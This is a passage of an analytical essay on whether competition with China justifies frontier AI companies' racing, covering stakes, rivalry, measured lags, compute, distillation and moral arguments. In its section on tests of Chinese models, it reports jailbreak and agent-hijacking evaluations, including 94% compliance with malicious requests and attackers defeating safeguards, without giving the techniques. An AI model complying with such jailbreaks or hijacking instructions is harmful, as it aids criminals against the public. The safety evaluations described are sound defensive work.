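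Bauschard makes the more practical objection that national power also depends on energy, manufacturing, education, alliances, logistics and the ability to put AI to use, and that a lead of a few months in model capability may not outweigh these. He asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will survive the next model release. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October without changing what either country could do to the other.

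This objection can also count against the relaxed view. China is strong in manufacturing, so a modest lead in AI could give it a greater military advantage than the same lead would give the United States. If industry matters as much as Bauschard thinks, the United States also can't rely on better models alone to protect it.

Past leads have tended not to last either. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, without gaining a durable advantage in capability. The same argument applies to a Chinese lead, though it is usually made to warn against American complacency. American companies could presumably erode a Chinese lead in the same ways, unless AI had begun to improve itself fast enough to keep the leader ahead.

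The premise is therefore strongest if an intelligence explosion is near and humans can control the result. Bauschard sees a tension between these conditions, because it is not obvious why an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and nuclear weapons would remain an obedient tool of any government. Someone who expects slower progress can still think a Chinese lead would be bad, because it would bring more successful hacking, more bargaining power for Beijing and more surveillance technology on sale. But these harms are limited, and other countries could respond to them, so they justify smaller sacrifices than preventing a permanent world dictatorship would.

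### American-led AI as the alternative

Even if AI does bring dominance, the stakes depend on what each country would do with it. Suppose that China, having gained lasting dominance, would use it for permanent repression with probability *c*, and that the United States would do so with probability *u*. If *H* is the harm of permanent repression, the stakes of which country wins are

*S* = (*c* − *u*) × *H*

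As a made-up example, if *c* is 90% and *u* is 10%, the difference is 80 percentage points, but if *u* is 40%, it falls to 50. The premise can hold even for someone quite pessimistic about America, but the more pessimistic they are, the less a company can justify by pointing to China. The formula also leaves out the case in which nobody dominates, which many people would prefer to dominance by either country.

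There are two main reasons to think that *u* is not close to zero. One is that AI would weaken a restraint on leaders in democracies and dictatorships alike, which is their need for other people's cooperation. An American president who wanted to break the law today would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some would refuse. AI agents that obeyed whoever commanded them would remove that obstacle in the United States as well as in China. Rendall and colleagues make this point in response to Aschenbrenner, who feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. They argue that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

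The other reason is that the United States may not remain a reliable democracy. Some critics argue that anyone who builds AI for America is already strengthening an increasingly authoritarian state. They cite a February 2025 executive order that gave the president and the attorney general the final say on what the law means for the executive branch, and signs that the administration might defy court rulings. The order does not bind the courts, so it is weaker evidence than some of these critics suggest. But the Stakes premise requires American institutions to be working when the decisive advantage arrives and for as long as it lasts, which is a much stronger claim than that they work now.

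Other sceptics question whether a Chinese win would be much worse at all. They point out that the American government also uses AI in war and could automate its sanctions against foreign critics. They also argue that the preoccupation with keeping power that makes people distrust the Chinese Communist Party gives it a strong motive to stop an AI that might escape its authority, and that the Chinese state is already closely involved in the country's AI industry.

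The argument about motive has some force, but a motive helps only if leaders learn of the danger in time. In an authoritarian system, officials have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who warns the public may go to prison. An American engineer who sees the same danger can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress, though the government may still do nothing. The motive also doesn't reduce the harm from an authoritarian lead if AI stays under control, which is the situation the Stakes premise is mostly about.

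Defenders of the premise can point to four restraints that exist in the United States and are weak or absent in China: elections, courts, the press and companies that can refuse government demands. Elections let voters remove a government that misuses AI, provided it has not already used AI to prevent its removal. Courts can order officials to stop, though they depend on officials to comply. The press can expose abuses. The Future of Life Institute describes how Amodei, pressed about an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's model. Such public questioning would be almost unthinkable in China, but his answer also showed that a supplier may know little about how its model is used.

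Companies can refuse too, as Anthropic did when it turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. A Chinese developer could hardly refuse the People's Liberation Army openly. But a refusal restrains a government only if no other supplier takes the work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but had reversed those bans by 2026, while xAI was already seeking defence partnerships.

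These restraints make it reasonable to think that *u* is well below *c* today, and most of the case for the Stakes premise rests on them. They are part of the American political system, and an American lead does not guarantee that they will last. If AI weakened them before the United States won, much of the reason for preferring an American victory would disappear.

### Tests of Chinese models

Supporters of the premise often add that Chinese developers are careless about safety. The figure they quote most comes from a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, part of NIST, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference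 models. CAISI also reported that AI agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.

A gap of that size is unlikely to be an accident, but its meaning depends on how the test was designed. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the developers' own services. This can be true only of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. The results would therefore not reflect any extra filters in DeepSeek's own service. That is the right test for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's online service. CAISI's political position is also a reason for some caution.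 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

Newer tests give a more mixed picture. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in building software exploits that had no openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the American models had their developers' additional safeguards switched on.

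DeepSeek seems to have improved less. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found in May that low-skill attackers could defeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. In October, a Chinese safety group found that a newer DeepSeek model behaved better than earlier versions but still had gaps in its safety controls, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

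Chinese developers also have a poor record of disclosure. In Anthropic's count, three of 13 companies had published any safety results, and a single published test was enough for a company to qualify. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a newer study that counts models instead. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The percentage also probably exaggerates the problem among frontier models, because the study includes years when safety reports were less common everywhere and many of the 857 models can't have been at the frontier.

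Some developers outside China are careless too. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, each received a D-. America's xAI failed, as did France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. The reviewers thought that Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, since neither company had published a safety framework.

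Chinese regulators are also starting to address the risks that worry Western researchers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing safety organisation, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the dangers of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. That month it also covered a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework and Zhipu's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in July 2025 by a government research institute that rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk. Most of the institute's other results are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which developers need to improve. It is too early to know how much the new rules will change what companies do.

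### Unsafe models and authoritarian values

These tests mostly measure whether a model is unsafe, meaning that it helps criminals or terrorists, or acts against the wishes of the people running it. The harm at the centre of the Stakes premise is that a model serves authoritarian values by doing what an authoritarian government wants, such as hiding facts from citizens or picking out dissidents. A model can do this because its operators control it well. A model that nobody could jailbreak would be a more dependable censor, and an army would much rather have a drone that always obeyed.

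The two harms therefore need different evidence. DeepSeek's 94% is evidence of careless development. The results on Communist Party narratives and on censorship in Chinese are more relevant to authoritarian values, though they cover what models say rather than what a government could do with them. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI address both subjects, requiring services to protect users and to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese company that becomes more compliant can therefore become safer in some respects while also becoming more useful to the Party.

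Unsafe Chinese models and an unaccountable Chinese government also need different remedies. Better testing, shared research and stricter Chinese rules could make the models safer, which would benefit Western developers too, because a released open-weight model can do damage anywhere. But these measures would not make the government answerable to its citizens.

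## Whether China is racing and how close it is

The Rivalry premise is that China is trying to lead in AI, will continue if democracies stop, and is close to the lead. "Trying to lead" is ambiguous. A government might race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because it expects the winner to dominate the world. It might seek technological leadership for wealth, security and prestige. Or it might mainly want to spread AI through its economy, which requires good, cheap models but not the best in the world. The most alarming versions of the Stakes premise depend on a race to superintelligence, the aim for which there is least evidence.

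### Where the story of a race comes from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks American technologists and policymakers have created a misleading story about a race to AGI. He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and the two saw no sign of a state programme like the Manhattan Project.

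Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, begins its account in 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official came to see the warning as a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Nearly everyone Transformer quotes promoting the idea of a race is an American executive, investor or official.

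Many of these people stood to gain from government contracts or lighter rules, which is a good reason to check their claims. But they would have had the same motive to talk about a race whether or not there was one, so only evidence about China can settle whether the race is real.

### What China's leaders and companies want

China's most comprehensive AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to work across the country's industries. Transformer reports that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. Official documents can conceal a government's plans, so its use of resources is better evidence. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably gather its scarce chips into one or two large projects, but the Chinese government has made no concerted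 move to do so. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

But this evidence is limited because American companies are pursuing AGI even though their government has not gathered the country's chips into one project either, and Chinese companies could do the same. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective.

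Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than their ambitions require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison may already be out of date. CAISI reports that Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion by mid-July, and that the company planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more.

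The case that China wants technological leadership is much stronger. Its government announced that goal in 2017. According to Anthropic, the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and it set up a national chip investment fund years before the American export controls. Anthropic also says that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces, which would explain why the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek's models. Anthropic has an interest in making China look ambitious, but it is unsurprising for a large state to invest in chips and military AI.

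Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see the AI+ Initiative as the Chinese government's attempt to move its economy away from low-cost exports, while Anthropic sees it as a way for China to gain an advantage with slightly weaker models. Both could be right. But if adoption is China's most likely route to an advantage, a Western developer would do little to block it by training a better model. Democracies would have to adopt AI faster themselves.

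China would almost certainly keep spreading AI even if democracies stopped, because its reasons include economic growth and demographic problems, neither of which depends on what America does. It is less clear whether China would keep pursuing superintelligence, and American behaviour could affect that. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling.

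Even Aschenbrenner, who urged America to win, wrote in 2024 about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. The rival that would best justify an all-out race is therefore one that may appear later, possibly in response to America's own racing. A developer can still prepare for that rival, but it should describe the danger as a possibility.

### The race among American companies

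Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but they say it is between American companies. The late-November user ranking of models on the website Arena fits this description. IT之家 reports that a new Google model had just taken third place from one of Meta's, and that only two points separated the seventh model from the tenth. No Chinese model was in the top twenty.

If the fastest race is between American companies, American policy could reduce much of the pressure on them, and a law slowing them all would not need China's consent. A company that blames China for its haste should then be able to explain why it would still hurry if its American competitors slowed down too.

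Its defenders reply that competition between American companies keeps America ahead, so the two races are hard to separate. They also reply that Chinese companies do exert commercial pressure, at least on prices. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it charged 40% less than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American developers are "clearly worried", which he infers from their lobbying in Washington against open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

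### How evaluators measure the distance

The most careful public estimates come from CAISI, which treats AI models as students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a more capable model has a better one. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots the best American and Chinese models by release date. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag.

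CAISI (2026) used this method in the spring and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The estimates differed mainly because of the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, close to the best American models. On a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another language, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so private tests are less likely to overstate a model's ability. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, which a company promoting its own model has less reason to do.

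In July, CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it matched an American model from February, a lag of about four months. UK AISI compared open-weight models with the closed models they most resembled and, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

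Estimates of China's lag are lowest on the day a Chinese developer releases a model. If a model is four months behind at release and the next one comes six months later, the lag can grow to ten months in between. China's many developers reduce this variation because they release at different times and keep overtaking one another. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in CAISI's tests of November 2025, and DeepSeek had it the following spring. Gul argues that having so many competitive developers makes China harder to beat than any single company would be. The estimates also cover only models that evaluators can test, so they miss any that developers on either side keep private.

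### From Kimi K3 to the models of late 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On Arena, it ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (the visible parts of websites and apps). It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text. American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but Axios wrote in its headline that the lead was gone.

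The first government tests a week later did not support that. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. It completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. These tests covered only hacking, and American models may be unusually strong at it. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged the model as a whole to be at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because testers ran it at maximum effort. He also said that the frontier now moves further each month than it used to.

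That remark helps explain why the gap in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions. If progress speeds up, a follower can cut its lag from eight months to six and still fall further behind in ability.

Percentages are harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. A gap like this can shrink because Chinese models have improved, or because the tests have become so easy that every good model scores near the top.

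In user votes, Chinese models fell well down the rankings in autumn, but the gap in voters' preferences stayed small. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was fifth on Arena in early August, 13 points behind the leader. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd, 39 points behind. Under the usual formula for such scores, voters prefer the leader in about 52 of 100 comparisons when the gap is 13 points, and in about 56 when it is 39. Most users would barely notice the difference in ordinary conversation.

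Harder tasks showed a much larger gap. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports the 8 December scores on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth in the world with 47. The gap was only four points in January, but the two figures are not fully comparable because Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and complex multi-step tasks. The most recent change is better evidence of the trend. In little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

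Chinese models were also losing their advantage on price. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for $1.01.

Chinese developers may fall further behind. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Zhipu's GLM-5.5 to new American limits on the use of overseas data centres and stricter measures against distillation. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate that puts the current gap at four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026)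 warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

### Why compute gives a different answer

China is much further behind in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans which forecasts that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, its leading American counterpart, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis measures computing power by total processing performance, which is the operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Anthropic also cites a study which estimates that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

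These are outside analysts' forecasts, and they measure different things. The Huawei figure compares one year's planned production at two companies. It understates China's compute by leaving out the American chips that Chinese developers already own, smuggle in or rent abroad, and it understates America's by leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. The elevenfold figure is more relevant to training models because it compares the compute each country can use, but it depends on a policy that Washington had not fully adopted when Anthropic wrote. The ratio between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu reports an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

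Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model grows about fivefold a year. By a rough calculation, if capability depended only on that compute, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's would be about 18 months behind, and one with 4% would be about two years behind. The measured lag is much shorter, at four to eight months.

The calculation is too simple to be a forecast, partly because much of a country's compute goes to serving customers. But Chinese developers are clearly doing more with less. Anthropic credits their talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which lets followers benefit from the leader's progress. China would still have its skilled engineers if Washington closed the gaps, so stricter controls would probably widen the lag by less than the compute figures suggest.

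Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers call the chip shortage one of the main limits on their progress, and it quotes one executive saying that a supply of restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. This is fairly good evidence because such statements go against the executives' own interest by giving Washington a reason to keep the export controls.

### Who uses the models

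China is ahead on some measures of adoption. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, counts the tokens (short pieces of text) that those models read and write. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the second week of October, compared with 19 trillion for American models. It was the 24th week in a row that Chinese models had led.

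Those numbers leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also favour cheap models, which people use for large volumes of simple work. Chinese models can be the most used on one large platform even though customers pay far more for American ones. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

China can be months behind in capability, years behind in compute and ahead in some kinds of use at the same time. Which measure matters depends on the harm. The capability of the best model matters most for a sudden military or hacking advantage. Compute matters more for monitoring a whole population or running millions of AI researchers at once. If the worry is that other countries will depend on Chinese technology, adoption matters most, and an American lead in capability has not been enough to keep China from leading in some kinds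 of use.

### Claiming a large gap and a small one

If China is far behind, competition with it would justify few compromises. A Western developer with a two-year lead could spend extra months on testing or turn down a troubling contract and still be ahead.

A small gap makes the threat more urgent and leaves less time to spare. A six-week delay uses up about a sixth of an eight-month lead and a third of a four-month one. But a small gap also limits what a developer gains by rushing, because its rival will have the same ability a few months later. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor argues that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. A small gap is therefore a better reason to protect a lead through security and export controls than to release models sooner.

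Advocates of the competition argument sometimes claim both that America and its allies have a strong lead and that China is close behind. In *2028*, Anthropic says that America and its allies compete "from a position of great strength" and that their lead in compute seems to be growing. It also says that Chinese developers are "not far behind" and that the chance to secure a lead may not last. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap.

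These statements can all be true, because the lead over China is large in compute and small in models. The gap in models also narrowed in early summer and widened again in autumn. But both claims support export controls, since a large lead in compute suggests that the controls work and a small lead in models suggests that they should be tighter. A company that makes both claims can find support for its position in almost any new measurement.

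The risk is greater when a developer is defending its own conduct. It can cite the small lead when asked to slow down and the large one when asked whether America can win at all. It could prevent this by stating in advance which measure it relies on and how long a lead would allow it to take more time. Amodei's proposal that developers slow down by no more than their lead allows requires a figure for that lead, and using eight months instead of four would double the time available for safety work.

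## What difference one company at the frontier makes

The Contribution premise is about how much one company adds to the American lead. The size of the lead doesn't show this, because several companies contribute to it. We can estimate it by imagining that Anthropic closed tomorrow while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI carried on.

Without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best American score on the Artificial Analysis index would be about 60 points, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached by early November. The American lead over the best Chinese model would fall from 18 points to about 13. At the recent pace of American progress, the remaining companies could make up the difference in about four weeks. If OpenAI or Meta closed instead, the lead would stay at 18 points, because Fable 5.2 would still be on sale.

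The United States would also lose Anthropic's future models, but it would keep most of what the company needed to build them. Competitors would probably take over Anthropic's data centres, because chips are scarce, and hire many of its researchers. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. If so, the closure would do little lasting damage, since another company could use the same chips.

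Some things would be lost in the move, including the knowledge of teams that broke up and the work of people who left the industry. In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even if everyone who shared his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would "snap up all the investment and capital" and a lot of the talent.

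In November 2026 Anthropic took a much smaller step than closing, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so closing the company would postpone those capabilities for longer. A reasonable guess is that closure would shrink the American lead by a few weeks, or perhaps a couple of months, and that the lead would recover within a year.

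After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, critics recalled Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. The new front-runner would almost certainly be American. Anthropic's statement is a fair argument against pausing alone, but it also implies that the company is not what keeps America ahead of China.

### Five companies and one lead

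A defender can reply that five companies are safer than four because some of them may stumble. How much safer depends on the number. Suppose each of *n* American developers has a chance *f* of falling behind China, and that their failures are independent. One company makes the difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which has a probability of

*f* ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 30%, a lone American developer lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 70 percentage points. One of two developers lowers it by 21 points, and one of five lowers it by about 0.6 points. The more American companies there are at the frontier, the less the competition with China can justify what any one of them does to stay there.

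In practice, developers' failures would be correlated. A war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment could set back every American developer at once, including the fifth company, so having that company would offer little protection against either.

A company makes more difference when it does something that its American competitors would not do in its place. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers and its lobbying for export controls may be examples. Both slow China down rather than speed America up. Building leading models probably gives Anthropic's lobbying more weight, but a company does not need the very best model for officials in Washington to listen to it.

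### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* distinguishes two excuses that people often treat as one. One is that a person's contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that somebody else would make it anyway.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could become innocent by dividing the theft this way. He held that when a hundred such acts together cause a harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

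Frontier developers are in a similar position. Each may be right that the race would go on without it, but the race is made up of their combined work. On Glover's view, each company is responsible for its share of the danger. It can then also claim a share of the credit for the American lead, even if the lead would survive its closure. But a company can't reasonably say that its leaving would barely reduce the danger and also that the lead depends on it, because if others would replace its work, they would replace the benefits as well as the harms.

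Karnofsky's reply to Wiblin implies that if safety-minded people speed up AI only slightly by taking part, they do little harm by racing but also little to keep America ahead. The case for their taking part then depends on what they do differently from the people who would replace them.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with poor health, a family to support and no job. An older colleague offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the job will instead go to a man without George's scruples, who would pursue the research with greater zeal. If only outcomes count, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this answer came too easily, because it treats George's deepest convictions as one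 more item to weigh and makes what he must do with his life depend on another man's plans.

A company that claims a worse developer would otherwise take its place at the frontier is making the colleague's argument. But George would do good in the laboratory by working slowly, and a frontier developer can't do that and keep its place. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, so it is at least as zealous as the companies that would replace it, and it has to claim that it is equally fast and more careful.

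The colleague also knew exactly who would replace George. But if Anthropic closed, its customers, chips and staff would go to several companies, some more careful than others. Anthropic should therefore be compared with a mixture of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the rest, since comparing it with only the most reckless of them overstates what it adds.

George might also change. After ten years in the laboratory, with a mortgage and a promotion, he might be no different from the man he kept out. Commercial pressure creates the same danger for a company. Each compromise it makes to stay at the frontier can make it more like its competitors, which weakens the reason to prefer it. A company that was better than its competitors in 2023 would have to show that it still is.

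Williams's point about conviction applies less directly to a company, which has no conscience of its own, than to the people who work there. Someone may reasonably refuse to build a dangerous technology even if a less scrupulous person will take the job.

### How leaders help their followers

A leading developer can also reduce the country's lead, because followers learn from it, and the best-documented way they do so is distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, gives the largest public figures. It collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies exchanged at least 44.8 million messages with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.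 MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

These are the accuser's own counts, they cover different periods, and they do not closely match the quality of the companies' models. DeepSeek had the smallest count by far, yet in the spring of 2026 it had the best Chinese model in American government tests. It may have distilled other companies' models, or a few well-chosen questions may help more than millions of ordinary ones. As SCSP acknowledges, benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

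*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes how distillation works in practice, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work.

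An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their answers, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more credit.

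Followers learn in other ways too. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and each additional American company at the frontier gives thieves another target. Engineers change jobs and take what they know with them. Developers publish methods, and ideas travel in both directions between the two countries. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers use American models as tools in their own AI research, which helps them even if they never train on those models' answers.

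A company that releases a new kind of model shows its competitors that such a model can be built, even if it keeps its methods secret. Knowing this lets them skip some of the experiments that the leader had to pay for. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 and did not explain in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type, four months later.

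All this makes the Contribution premise harder to satisfy. The company that is first with something new adds most to America's lead, but it also gives followers the most to copy. A company would give China little to copy if it only matched its American competitors, but then it would add little to the lead.

### If American releases slowed

If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a slowdown in America would also slow China. *America First*, an essay on pacing written soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, suggests that American developers might therefore be able to slow the frontier without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model comes from public American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) asks how far behind Chinese models would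 be if America slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from America through channels such as distillation, espionage and chip smuggling.

A simple model shows why that division matters. Let the leader's capability grow by *g* points a month. Let the follower gain *h* points a month from its own work, plus a fraction *k* of the gap between them, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The gap stops changing when it reaches (*g* − *h*)/*k* points. Dividing by *g* converts this into months:

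lag = (1 − *h*/*g*) / *k*

If the follower made no progress of its own, *h* would be zero and the lag would be 1/*k* months however fast the leader moved, so the leader could halve its pace and still end up as many months ahead. If instead half of the follower's progress were its own and it were six months behind, halving the leader's pace would gradually close the gap in capability, with about two-thirds of it gone in the first year. Some American officials call distillation the main reason for China's progress. If they are right, that is a reason to think America can slow down without losing its lead.

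*America First* adds that developers could release models more slowly while continuing their internal work. Followers would have less to copy, and the leader would keep its private advantage. Commercial pressure discourages this because an unreleased model earns no money from customers. Slowing releases would also require an agreement among American companies, or a law. If Anthropic alone held back its models, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's, and the research papers that Reuters describes in detail all used OpenAI models.

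### The race to the top

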